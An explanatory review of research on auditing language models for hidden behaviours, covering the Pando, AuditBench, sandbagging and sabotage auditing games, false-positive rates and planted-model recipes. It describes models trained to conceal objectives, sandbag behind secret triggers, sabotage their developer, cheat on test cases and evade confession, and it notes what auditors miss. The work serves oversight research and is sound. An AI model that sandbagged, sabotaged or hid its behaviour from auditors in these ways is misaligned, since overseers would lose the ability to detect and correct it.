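where I is in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. If the tool only repeats what the auditor could already work out, I is zero and so is the gain. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The limit applies to an ideal predictor, but a real auditing agent may use its examples poorly. A tool could then improve the agent's accuracy without adding information, by highlighting a pattern the agent had missed.

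### Ten examples and one tool

In each audit, the agent sees the model's answers to ten random inputs and has to predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the examples and writes down a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applies. The instructions to write and apply the rule stay the same, and only the extra information changes:

- *Prompting* starts the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", and lets the model finish the sentence.
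- *Gradient attribution* measures how strongly a small change to each field's words would push the model towards yes or no. *Relevance patching* (RelP) is a variant that changes how the calculation runs backwards through the network.
- The *logit lens* converts the activations at each layer into the words that the model would output if it stopped there.
- *Circuit tracing* maps the features that connect the input to the output.

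The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over all tree depths. The 90 per cent confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

| Information given to the agent | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and prompting | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
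| Examples and SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, no tool beat prompting, though RelP improved on the examples alone by 6.4 points. When models gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods gained roughly 3 to 5 points over the examples alone. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any of the three cases. When the explanations were false, prompting did slightly worse than the examples alone because the agent sometimes accepted them as true.

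A simple program shows that the agent did not use all the information in the examples. The program generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten examples and let the rest vote. It scored 77.1 per cent on models with no explanation and 78.5 per cent on models with false ones, compared with 78.7 per cent for RelP on the latter. The program has an unfair advantage because it considers only trees, and the rule is a tree. But an auditor who knew that the rule was a tree could have nearly matched RelP on the models with false explanations without looking inside them.

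How well agents identified the fields in the rule is better evidence that RelP adds information. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which counts both wrongly named and missed fields. On models with no explanation, the agent scored 61.6 per cent with the examples alone and 78.4 per cent with RelP, while the voting program scored 68.0. But knowing the right fields does not always lead to accurate predictions. A four-field tree has 16 possible endpoints, and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. At that depth, RelP raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent.

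RelP helped more with three examples than with ten. With three, its lead over the examples alone was about 10 points on models with no explanation or a false one.

The researchers also had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the auditing agent. It tried 78 versions, including several that used SAE features, and ended with one based on RelP and prompting. On models with false explanations, this version scored 79.5 per cent, less than a percentage point above RelP alone. The other tools' weaker results are therefore unlikely to be due to prompting alone.

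### What the task displays and what decides the output

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each method gives the fields, without an agent to interpret them. They used the 80 car-buying models with no explanation and the five fields that have only two values, such as colour.

A method may score "condition" higher than "colour" whatever the rule, or score "used" higher than "new". Neither difference helps an auditor, who needs scores that vary with whether the field is in that particular model's rule. The table shows how much of the variation in scores each factor explains, with the factors added one at a time from left to right.

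| Method | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and one set of SAE scores mostly reflect the model's current task. A feature for a car's condition is active when the text mentions condition, whether or not the model's decision depends on the car's condition. The feature's description may be accurate, but it does not help an auditor find the rule. The random networks led to a similar mistake when a probe detected sentiment in activations that the network had never learned to use.

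The SAE result reflects the whole procedure, not only the SAE. The SAEs came from Gemma before it was fine-tuned, and the scores count a feature only if its automatically written description mentions the field, so a feature that tracked the decision under another description would have scored nothing. How the models were trained may also matter. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of them with another recipe and found that the logit lens improved most where general ability did.

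Gradient methods also had an advantage because of how the test defines relevance. Zhong and colleagues count a field as relevant if changing it alters the model's answer more than 1 per cent of the time. Gradient attribution measures almost the same thing, but with small changes to the words' embeddings instead of new field values. The instructions that came with the gradient scores also told the agent that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. Defining relevance this way is reasonable for an audit that has to predict behaviour, but the test does not show that gradients are the best way to learn how a network works.

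### Right answers from a different mechanism

Zhong and colleagues checked their models' answers but not how the models compute them, and they do not claim that the models contain decision trees. Networks can produce identical outputs through different intermediate steps, even when the rule is very simple. To output 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1, a network could calculate "A or B, but not both", or it could check separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

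According to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks that learn to add as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2, can use at least two different algorithms. Which one a network uses can change abruptly with its width and the strength of its attention.

Part of Tracr's answer key became wrong when Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled network that sorts numbers, because the compression changed the network's mechanism. They froze the original weights and trained only a projection that squeezed the activations into fewer dimensions, with a penalty for departing from the original activations. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly. But the original had a separate direction for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version appeared to store the position as a single number. A method that correctly found this single number would be scored as wrong against the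 key.

Pando largely avoids this problem because it scores predictions against the model's actual answers and identifies relevant fields by changing the inputs. An agent can describe the wrong mechanism and still get full marks if its predictions are right. Pando is therefore a fair test of whether a tool helps predict decisions of this kind. It would be unfair to use its trees as an answer key for circuit tracing and mark down a trace for not looking like a tree.

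Interventions can rule out some candidate mechanisms but may leave more than one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the "exactly one" rule, then searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also tested two different algorithms with interchange interventions, and both algorithms passed every test.

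InterpBench's networks are less prone to this problem because strict training also requires everything outside the chosen circuit to have no effect, which rules out many rival circuits elsewhere in the network. However, the circuit's components are whole attention heads and layers, and training tests them only by swapping their entire activations, so it doesn't determine how each component works internally. In a compiled network, the compiler sets every weight, which determines the internal workings too. Only the compiled network therefore provides complete ground truth for claims about individual neurons or directions, but it also resembles a language model the least.

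## Can models with planted behaviours measure the error of an audit?

The auditor in Pando knew that each model followed a rule that used some of ten listed fields. Someone auditing a real language model doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for, or whether there is one. In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

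In an early auditing game, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes in four tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent, and all four teams worked on the same model. The teams cannot repeat the test because they now know the answer.

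Researchers can run an AI agent through the same game as often as they like, because it remembers nothing from earlier runs. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the same objective in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. They had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on a new one.

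### Fifty-six models and one investigator

A single model can't show which behaviours an auditor tends to miss. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose 14 behaviours to plant across them. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another becomes sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to a specific law.

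Each behaviour was planted in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, the model learns from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that shows the behaviour. During the audit, a short instruction tells the model that it is PRISM-4.

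Many of these models confessed to their planted behaviour when asked about themselves, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained one version on examples with the confessions removed, and the other also on confessions marked as bad answers. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment make 56 models. In a check with 50 scenarios each, all 56 showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

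The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. At the end it submits up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is correct. The agent ran 16 times for each pairing of target model and configuration, or 11,648 times in all.

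Three of the tools change how the target model produces text. *Prefilling* makes it begin its reply with words the agent chose, *user sampling* makes it write the user's message instead of its own, and *text completion* makes it continue text outside any chat. Each has a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once. *Petri* is an automated auditor that holds many test conversations and summarises them. *Honesty steering* pushes the target's activations in a direction that separates honest from dishonest answers.

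| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

None of the five white-box tools did as well as the scaffolded ones. The best two white-box tools were *activation oracles* (language models that describe activations in words) and a kind of steering based on confessions. Each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little.

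These averages combine very different results. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since its overall average was 58.0 per cent, it must have succeeded in only about 31 per cent of runs on models trained on transcripts. The hardest models were those trained on transcripts and on confessions marked as bad. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. A different mix of planted models would therefore have given different overall averages. The averages also include 12 models on which the researchers had tuned the tools.

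### Why useful evidence goes unused

Some tools produced good evidence that did not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. The simplest cause is that the agent didn't use the tool, as happened in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion. When the agent could prefill the start of the target's response, it often used words that the target would probably have chosen anyway. Scaffolding helps because it doesn't rely on the agent to think of good inputs or keep trying new ones.

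Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. It then missed behaviours it would normally have found, such as animal welfare, which it found in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising the count from 17 to 41. Honesty steering made the targets claim faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

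Even when the agent saw the right evidence, it did not always form the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

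The evidence from the tools did sometimes help the agent. On one of the models with planted scepticism of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two scaffolded tools. A low score for a tool in AuditBench therefore means that this agent got little from it, and a more capable agent might get more.

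### Ten guesses and no clean models

All these success rates measure sensitivity, because every target had a planted behaviour. They may also overstate it, because any of an agent's ten guesses could be right by luck. Suppose each guess independently has a 3 per cent chance of matching the planted behaviour by luck. The probability that all ten miss is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so an agent that learned nothing about the model would still succeed in about 26 per cent of runs.

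If S is the observed success rate and L is the success rate from luck alone, the share f of runs in which the agent really finds the behaviour follows from

S = f + (1 − f)L

If L is 26 per cent, the figure for chat alone falls from 35.5 per cent to about 13, and the figure for the best tool falls from 58.0 per cent to 43. The best tool's figure would then be more than three times that of chat alone, compared with 1.6 times before the correction.

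The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and the true figure probably varies a lot between behaviours. An auditor is more likely to guess that a chatbot flatters users than that it gives special treatment to people from Anthropic. Lucky guesses can't have contributed much to the results on the model where chat alone succeeded in 1 run of 16. The agent is also instructed to report a specific behaviour and what triggers it, which makes lucky matches rarer.

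Researchers could use the existing runs to measure how often an audit succeeds by luck. For example, they could ask the judge whether any of the ten guesses about the animal welfare model describes flattery. This applies label shuffling to audits. If guesses about other models match flattery in half of all runs, a 60 per cent success rate on the flattery models is only 10 percentage points better than luck.

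False positives are a separate problem from luck, and can only be measured on models with nothing planted. AuditBench's agent would need new instructions to measure them. It is currently told, and reminded as it works, that researchers have planted a behaviour, and it is encouraged to submit close to the maximum number of guesses. It would presumably submit guesses on an ordinary model too, giving a false positive rate close to 100 per cent. This does no harm when comparing tools, but an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release must be able to report finding nothing.

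Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many clean models. Suppose an auditor examines 20 and raises no false alarm. If the true false positive rate were 14 per cent, this would still happen with probability 0.86²⁰, or about 5 per cent. The result therefore rules out only rates above about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With a false positive rate of 14 per cent and a sensitivity of 58 per cent, about four in five of the models the audit flagged would be clean if one model in 20 had a hidden behaviour.

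To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need to audit about 300 clean models without a false alarm. Running the same audit 300 times on one clean model would not be enough, because all the runs would share whatever is unusual about that model.

### What auditors reported about clean models

None of the published audits discussed here comes near 300 clean models, but several include a few. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, which is when a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. One team prepared five models. Three were benign, and the other two, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. A second team, which did not know which were which, estimated the probability that each was sandbagging. It worked first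 without training the models, and later with permission to train them.

| Model | Truth | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

Under the rules, an estimate of at least 90 per cent counted as catching a sandbagger, and one of at most 50 per cent as clearing a benign model. The auditors got one model right at first and two in the end. Before they could train the models, they flagged all three benign ones and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

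The first team designed the benign models to look suspicious, so the three false alarms don't give a typical error rate. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed weak for its size. Taylor and colleagues mention only one mistake in an easier practice game, a missed sandbagger. Clean models designed to look suspicious show how easily someone can mislead an audit, but measuring the false positive rate in everyday use requires ordinary clean models.

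The auditors' best method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored both sandbagging models to full performance, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hidden weakness, so the researchers confirmed that result afterwards. But the same training also raised some benign models' scores, so it is a good way to remove sandbagging but a poor way to detect it.

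A second blind audit went much better. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was a saboteur above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

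The automated part of the audit caught only one saboteur by itself. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid it. Those two scored worse than the released Sonnet 4.5 but no worse than the benign models. Treutlein and colleagues infer that the automated audit would have succeeded if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released one. But the benign models also scored worse than the released Sonnet 4.5, so an auditor who used it as the only clean comparison might have flagged all five models. Some of the difference came from fine-tuning in general, not sabotage.

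The audit raised no false alarms, but it included only two clean models, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 78 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The result is good evidence that this researcher can recognise open sabotage, though very weak evidence of how often the procedure would wrongly flag a harmless model.

In a third study, *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for owls or for the soft drink Fanta in a small Llama model and had agents look for an unknown preference. In about a quarter of sessions, the agents reported that the model favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. In about 60 per cent of those sessions, this was their only conclusion.

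Talaei and colleagues therefore reject the rule of flagging a model whenever any session reports a bias. If each session has a one-in-four chance of producing this false finding, five sessions would have a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of producing it at least once, and 30 sessions would almost certainly do so. Pooling runs raised the success rate in the Marks game, but it can also raise the false positive rate.

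They prefer to count how many sessions report the same preference. This helps rule out random errors, but the nuclear energy finding kept recurring, so it was not random. Before the researchers applied their method for amplifying hidden biases, the agents had found the real preferences in only 13 to 37 per cent of sessions. A false finding that appeared in 25 per cent of sessions would look just as convincing. To interpret the nuclear energy finding, an auditor would have to run the same agents on the unmodified Llama model. If nuclear energy came up equally often there, the planting could not be the cause, although the agents might still have noticed a real tendency in Llama.

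### Why a clean model is a weaker zero

The simulated judge has no unplanted behaviours, because its scores come from a formula, but nobody can list all the behaviours of a language model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, and they warn that agents may report real problems that nobody planted. These reports would count as wrong guesses under the answer key.

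Planting a behaviour can create others too. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for unintended behaviours. In 20.3 per cent of them, the target carried on past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. An agent that reported this behaviour would have been right but would have got no credit. Nearly all the cases came from models trained on confessions marked as bad. The researchers traced the behaviour to a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of affected replies fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining cases were errors by the detector.

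Benign models are no easier to make. Taylor and colleagues required theirs to score within five percentage points of the original models, because nobody can reliably tell a lost ability from a hidden one. Training distracting habits into Baobab and Maple lowered both models' scores on a hacking test by about ten points. The researchers had to exclude that test for these two models because they could no longer be sure that either was benign on it.

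A model can be clean for one audit question but not for another. One of Treutlein and colleagues' benign models gave a false and misleading report when it was acting as a monitor. The auditor was right to be concerned, but would have been wrong to call the model a saboteur. Similarly, the researchers' own graders found no clear signs of sabotage in the benign models, but when they looked for any flaw that might be subtle sabotage, they found some in every model. An audit's false positive rate therefore depends on what the auditor claims to have found.

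### Pairs, blind mixing and checks

A *paired control* avoids the need for a perfectly clean model. Researchers make two models in the same way, except that only one gets the planted behaviour, and compare the audit's results for the two. As in the paired galaxy cluster analysis, subtracting one result from the other cancels anything that affects both equally. Quirks of the original model and errors by the judge should cancel in this way.

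*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why the partner matters. The researchers made five such pairs from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. One model fails to warn users about obvious dangers, but only when its instructions suggest that nobody is checking its answers. Its partner always warns them. The researchers tried ten standard techniques for bringing out hidden behaviour, collecting 100 replies per technique from each model. The behaviours appeared at indistinguishable rates in the planted models and their partners. Without the partners, the researchers might have counted these replies as detections of the planted behaviour, when the techniques were producing it in any model.

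Their own method did tell the two models in each pair apart. They trained about 5 per cent of each model's adjustable weights on open examples of the bad behaviour. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned to show it more strongly than its partner did. The method failed when they trained too many weights, because both models learned the behaviour, or too few, because neither did.

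However, a partner trained to do the opposite is not quite neutral. A model trained to warn users in every situation may be slower than an ordinary model to learn not to, which would exaggerate the difference. Kane and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the five planted models with one another. Four of them readily learned their own behaviour but not the others. The exception was the model that leaves tasks unfinished, a behaviour that was hard to train into any of the five.

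They also tested the method on seven AuditBench models, which they chose because each clearly showed its planted behaviour. They compared these models with the original Qwen3-14B, which had neither the PRISM-4 training nor the training against confession. The AuditBench models learned related behaviours faster, but this other training could explain some of the difference. A better comparison would be an AuditBench model with a different planted behaviour.

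Pairs of models with and without a planted behaviour can also test an automated auditor. Anthropic's 2025 work includes an agent that writes a test for a behaviour that researchers describe to it. In 88 per cent of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent's task was much easier than an open search because it was told which behaviour to test for.

*Blind mixing* puts clean models among those with planted behaviours without telling the auditor which are which. If every model in a game has a planted behaviour, an auditor has no reason to stop looking or to report that there is nothing to find. If some are clean, as in the games run by Taylor and Treutlein's teams, an auditor who accuses every model will be wrong about some of them. This does not fully reproduce a real audit. Between 40 and 60 per cent of the models in these two games had planted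 behaviours, and an auditor who expects that many may accept weaker evidence than one who expects almost none. A game could hide the proportion from the auditors and vary it from round to round.

The remaining problem is how to score an unexpected finding. If it is true, counting it as an error is unfair to the auditor, but counting it as a success rewards auditors for reporting everything. Someone other than the auditor can instead check each finding by repeating the test many times on the audited model and on its partner.

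| Does the finding repeat? | Does the partner show it too? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The auditor's error, or a very rare behaviour |
| Yes | Yes | A quirk of the original model or of the shared training |
| Yes | No | The planted behaviour, or a side effect of planting it |

Sheshadri and colleagues did much of this with the other behaviours their scan had flagged. They sampled about 17,000 new replies from the affected models and found the behaviours in fewer than 1 per cent, so they concluded that the behaviours were probably chance events. Such a check can miss behaviours that are rare or need a trigger. If a behaviour appears in one reply in 1,000, a sample of 200 new replies has only an 18 per cent chance of containing it.

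## Does the training recipe of a planted model change the result?

A method that recognises a planted behaviour from side effects of the training may miss the same behaviour in a model that acquired it another way, so its measured sensitivity would be too high. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded far more often on models trained on documents than on models trained on transcripts, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not match the two kinds of model for how strongly they showed their behaviours. Other researchers have since tested the effect of the training recipe more directly.

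### Traces in unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 planted models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and one to express a love of cats.

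The researchers fed 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each planted model and to the model it was made from. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the planted model's and averaged over all passages:

δⱼ = average of (planted activation at token j − original activation at token j)

If planting had affected only the answers about cakes, this average would contain little about cakes, because the passages were about other things. They read the averages both by converting them into words and by adding a multiple of the average to the planted model's activations while it was writing, which exaggerates whatever the training had changed.

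Both readings revealed the topic of the training. Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to it, depending on the type of planting and the base model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers exaggerated the change in a model trained on baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a method for baking cakes.

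An agent based on GPT-5 was then given the readings and asked what the model had been trained to do. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the answer had roughly the right topic.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

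Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning about planted models. They repeated the comparison using the original model as it was before chat training, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planting. The agent did about as well as before. Ordinary chat training alone left little or no readable trace. A method that relies on such traces could therefore do very well on planted models but find nothing in a model whose behaviour came from broad training.

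The likely cause is that all the training documents share a topic. A model can predict them better by making cake words slightly more likely everywhere, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so. To test this, the researchers replaced one component of the planted model's activation h with the original model's:

h′ = h + P(h₀ − h)

Here h₀ is the original model's activation and P keeps only the part along δ. This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the trace was a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that replacing almost any component did some harm.

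If this explanation is right, adding unrelated text should weaken the trace, because a constant lean towards cakes would then make some predictions worse. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 documents reduced the trace considerably, and with 40,000 passages the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. However, one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so its trace may have become harder to read partly because the behaviour itself was weaker. Minder and colleagues advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it should.

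### A question that worked because of the documents' style

Some marks are obvious enough that an auditor can find them without access to activations. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts with synthetic documents. When they asked a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often named the planted fact. The question probably worked because the documents contained words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. A false belief learned from ordinary text would usually come without such words, so the same question might not reveal it.

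A white-box method may have used the same clue. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate planted false facts from true statements, and it succeeded for all but the most plausible facts. When they examined the probe with an SAE, some of the features it relied on responded to how normal or expected a statement was. They suspect that the probe detected the documents' tone of surprise. If so, its success does not show that the model represented the facts as false.

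Models were also told that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. They sometimes named the planted fact, but they did so about as often when told that they had learned something true. They named it because its topic had become prominent. For example, one model brought up a drug for the nerve disease ALS when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

The best remedy was to mix in unrelated web text and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. The model saw the tag but did not learn to write it, so it learned to produce the planted content mainly after the tag. The model could then almost never name the planted fact when asked what it had been trained on, but it still believed the fact nearly as strongly. The tag also gives the model a trigger that a naturally acquired belief would not have.

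### Seven recipes for the same quirk

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) planted each of three harmless quirks in several ways to isolate the effect of the recipe. The quirks were treating eight false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

Two of their three training methods, transcripts and synthetic documents, are also used in AuditBench. The third is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers applied each method to a finished model, once with the quirk data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data added, which gives six recipes.

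The seventh, *integrated DPO*, plants the quirk during the model's original training. The developers of OLMo, an open model, published all their training data, including 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues rewrote or added pairs equal to less than 2.5 per cent of that set, then repeated the DPO stage. The result approximates a model whose ordinary training data happened to favour Italian food.

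Combining three quirks, seven training recipes and two small base models (OLMo 2 and Gemma 3) gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly written data, for a total of 61.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, however it was trained. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until all recipes for a quirk produced it about equally often on relevant prompts. The rates were roughly 30 per cent for cakes, 12 per cent for Italian food and 75 per cent for submarines. They excluded the document-trained submarine models from the main comparison because an investigator could often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from ordinary replies.

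They then applied four readout methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main comparison, they applied all four to the difference between the planted model and an earlier version of it. To measure lucky matches, they also asked the judge for one quirk to score results from models with a different quirk. AuditBench lacks this kind of check. For activation oracles, they put the rate of lucky matches at no more than 6.4 per cent.

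The table shows how much probability the logit lens gave to words related to the quirk in the OLMo models, using the better of the last two layers.

| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 0.07% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Transcripts | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
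| Documents | 2.4% | 0.02% | left out |
| Documents with unrelated data | 2.1% | 0.01% | left out |

For the submarine quirk, the highest-scoring recipe scored 20 times as high as the lowest, though the models mentioned submarines about equally often. The ranking of recipes depends on the quirk. Plain transcripts came first for submarines but near the bottom for Italian food, and documents came first for cakes. Adding unrelated data to DPO halved the score for submarines but multiplied it by about 17 for Italian food. Many of the smallest scores are no higher than the logit lens gives by chance, so their order means little.

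The pattern was more consistent for activation oracles, which identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on average over the trained models, but in only 10.8 per cent for models trained with integrated DPO. Integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score for nearly every quirk and base model, and steering gave a similar result. These results are the study's best evidence that planting a behaviour more realistically makes it harder to identify.

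Unrelated data had a much less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered the score twice, clearly raised it twice and made little difference four times.

The training data and the base model also mattered. The submarine models trained on newly written data were harder to read with every recipe tested. Changing the base model altered the ranking of recipes for cakes but left it much the same for Italian food. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences between recipes. However, that test used only the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most of the models anyway.

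### Ninety-six students

Szablewski and colleagues also planted the quirks by *distillation*, in which a student model is trained on answers written by a teacher model. The teachers were 42 trained models and six that showed a quirk only because they were prompted to. Each teacher had two students, one trained with additional answers on unrelated subjects and one without. The student always came from the other base model, because earlier research had found that a teacher can pass on hidden traits to a student built on the same base model.

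Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the trained models, 16.3 per cent on students of trained teachers, and 5.6 per cent on students of DPO teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the quirk is easy to identify in trained models partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary answers, so it would learn the quirk without the style.

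The students of the six instructed teachers complicate this explanation, because oracles read them relatively well even though no oddly written training data was involved. However, some of these students showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, which could have made them easier to read, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The researchers recommend distilled students as inexpensive, difficult test cases. They are useful for that, but being hard to interpret does not necessarily make a model realistic. Few hidden behaviours in released models will have come from a small teacher model with a planted preference, such as one for submarines, and a benchmark made only of such students could make a useful method look worthless.

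### Checking more than the behaviour

Wang and colleagues argue that a planted model should also stay close to its original in general ability and style. They propose three requirements:

| Requirement | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is present | How often it appears with its trigger and without it |
| The model keeps its abilities | A test of general knowledge, a score for chat quality and, where relevant, a test in the model's field |
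| The model seems natural | Whether a judge can distinguish its written reasoning from the original's, and how many words read from the activation difference are about the behaviour |

Each ability and naturalness score is scaled so that 1 means no difference from the original. For example, if a judge identifies the source of the reasoning with accuracy d, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. Guessing gives d = 0.5 and a score of 1, and perfect identification gives a score of 0.

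Pando's car-buying models that had learned only to answer yes or no did poorly on some of these tests. Their chat quality was 86 per cent of the original model's, and their natural reasoning score was 0.47. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them with DPO on the same rules and to the same accuracy standard. The retrained models scored closer to the original on general knowledge, chat quality and natural reasoning.

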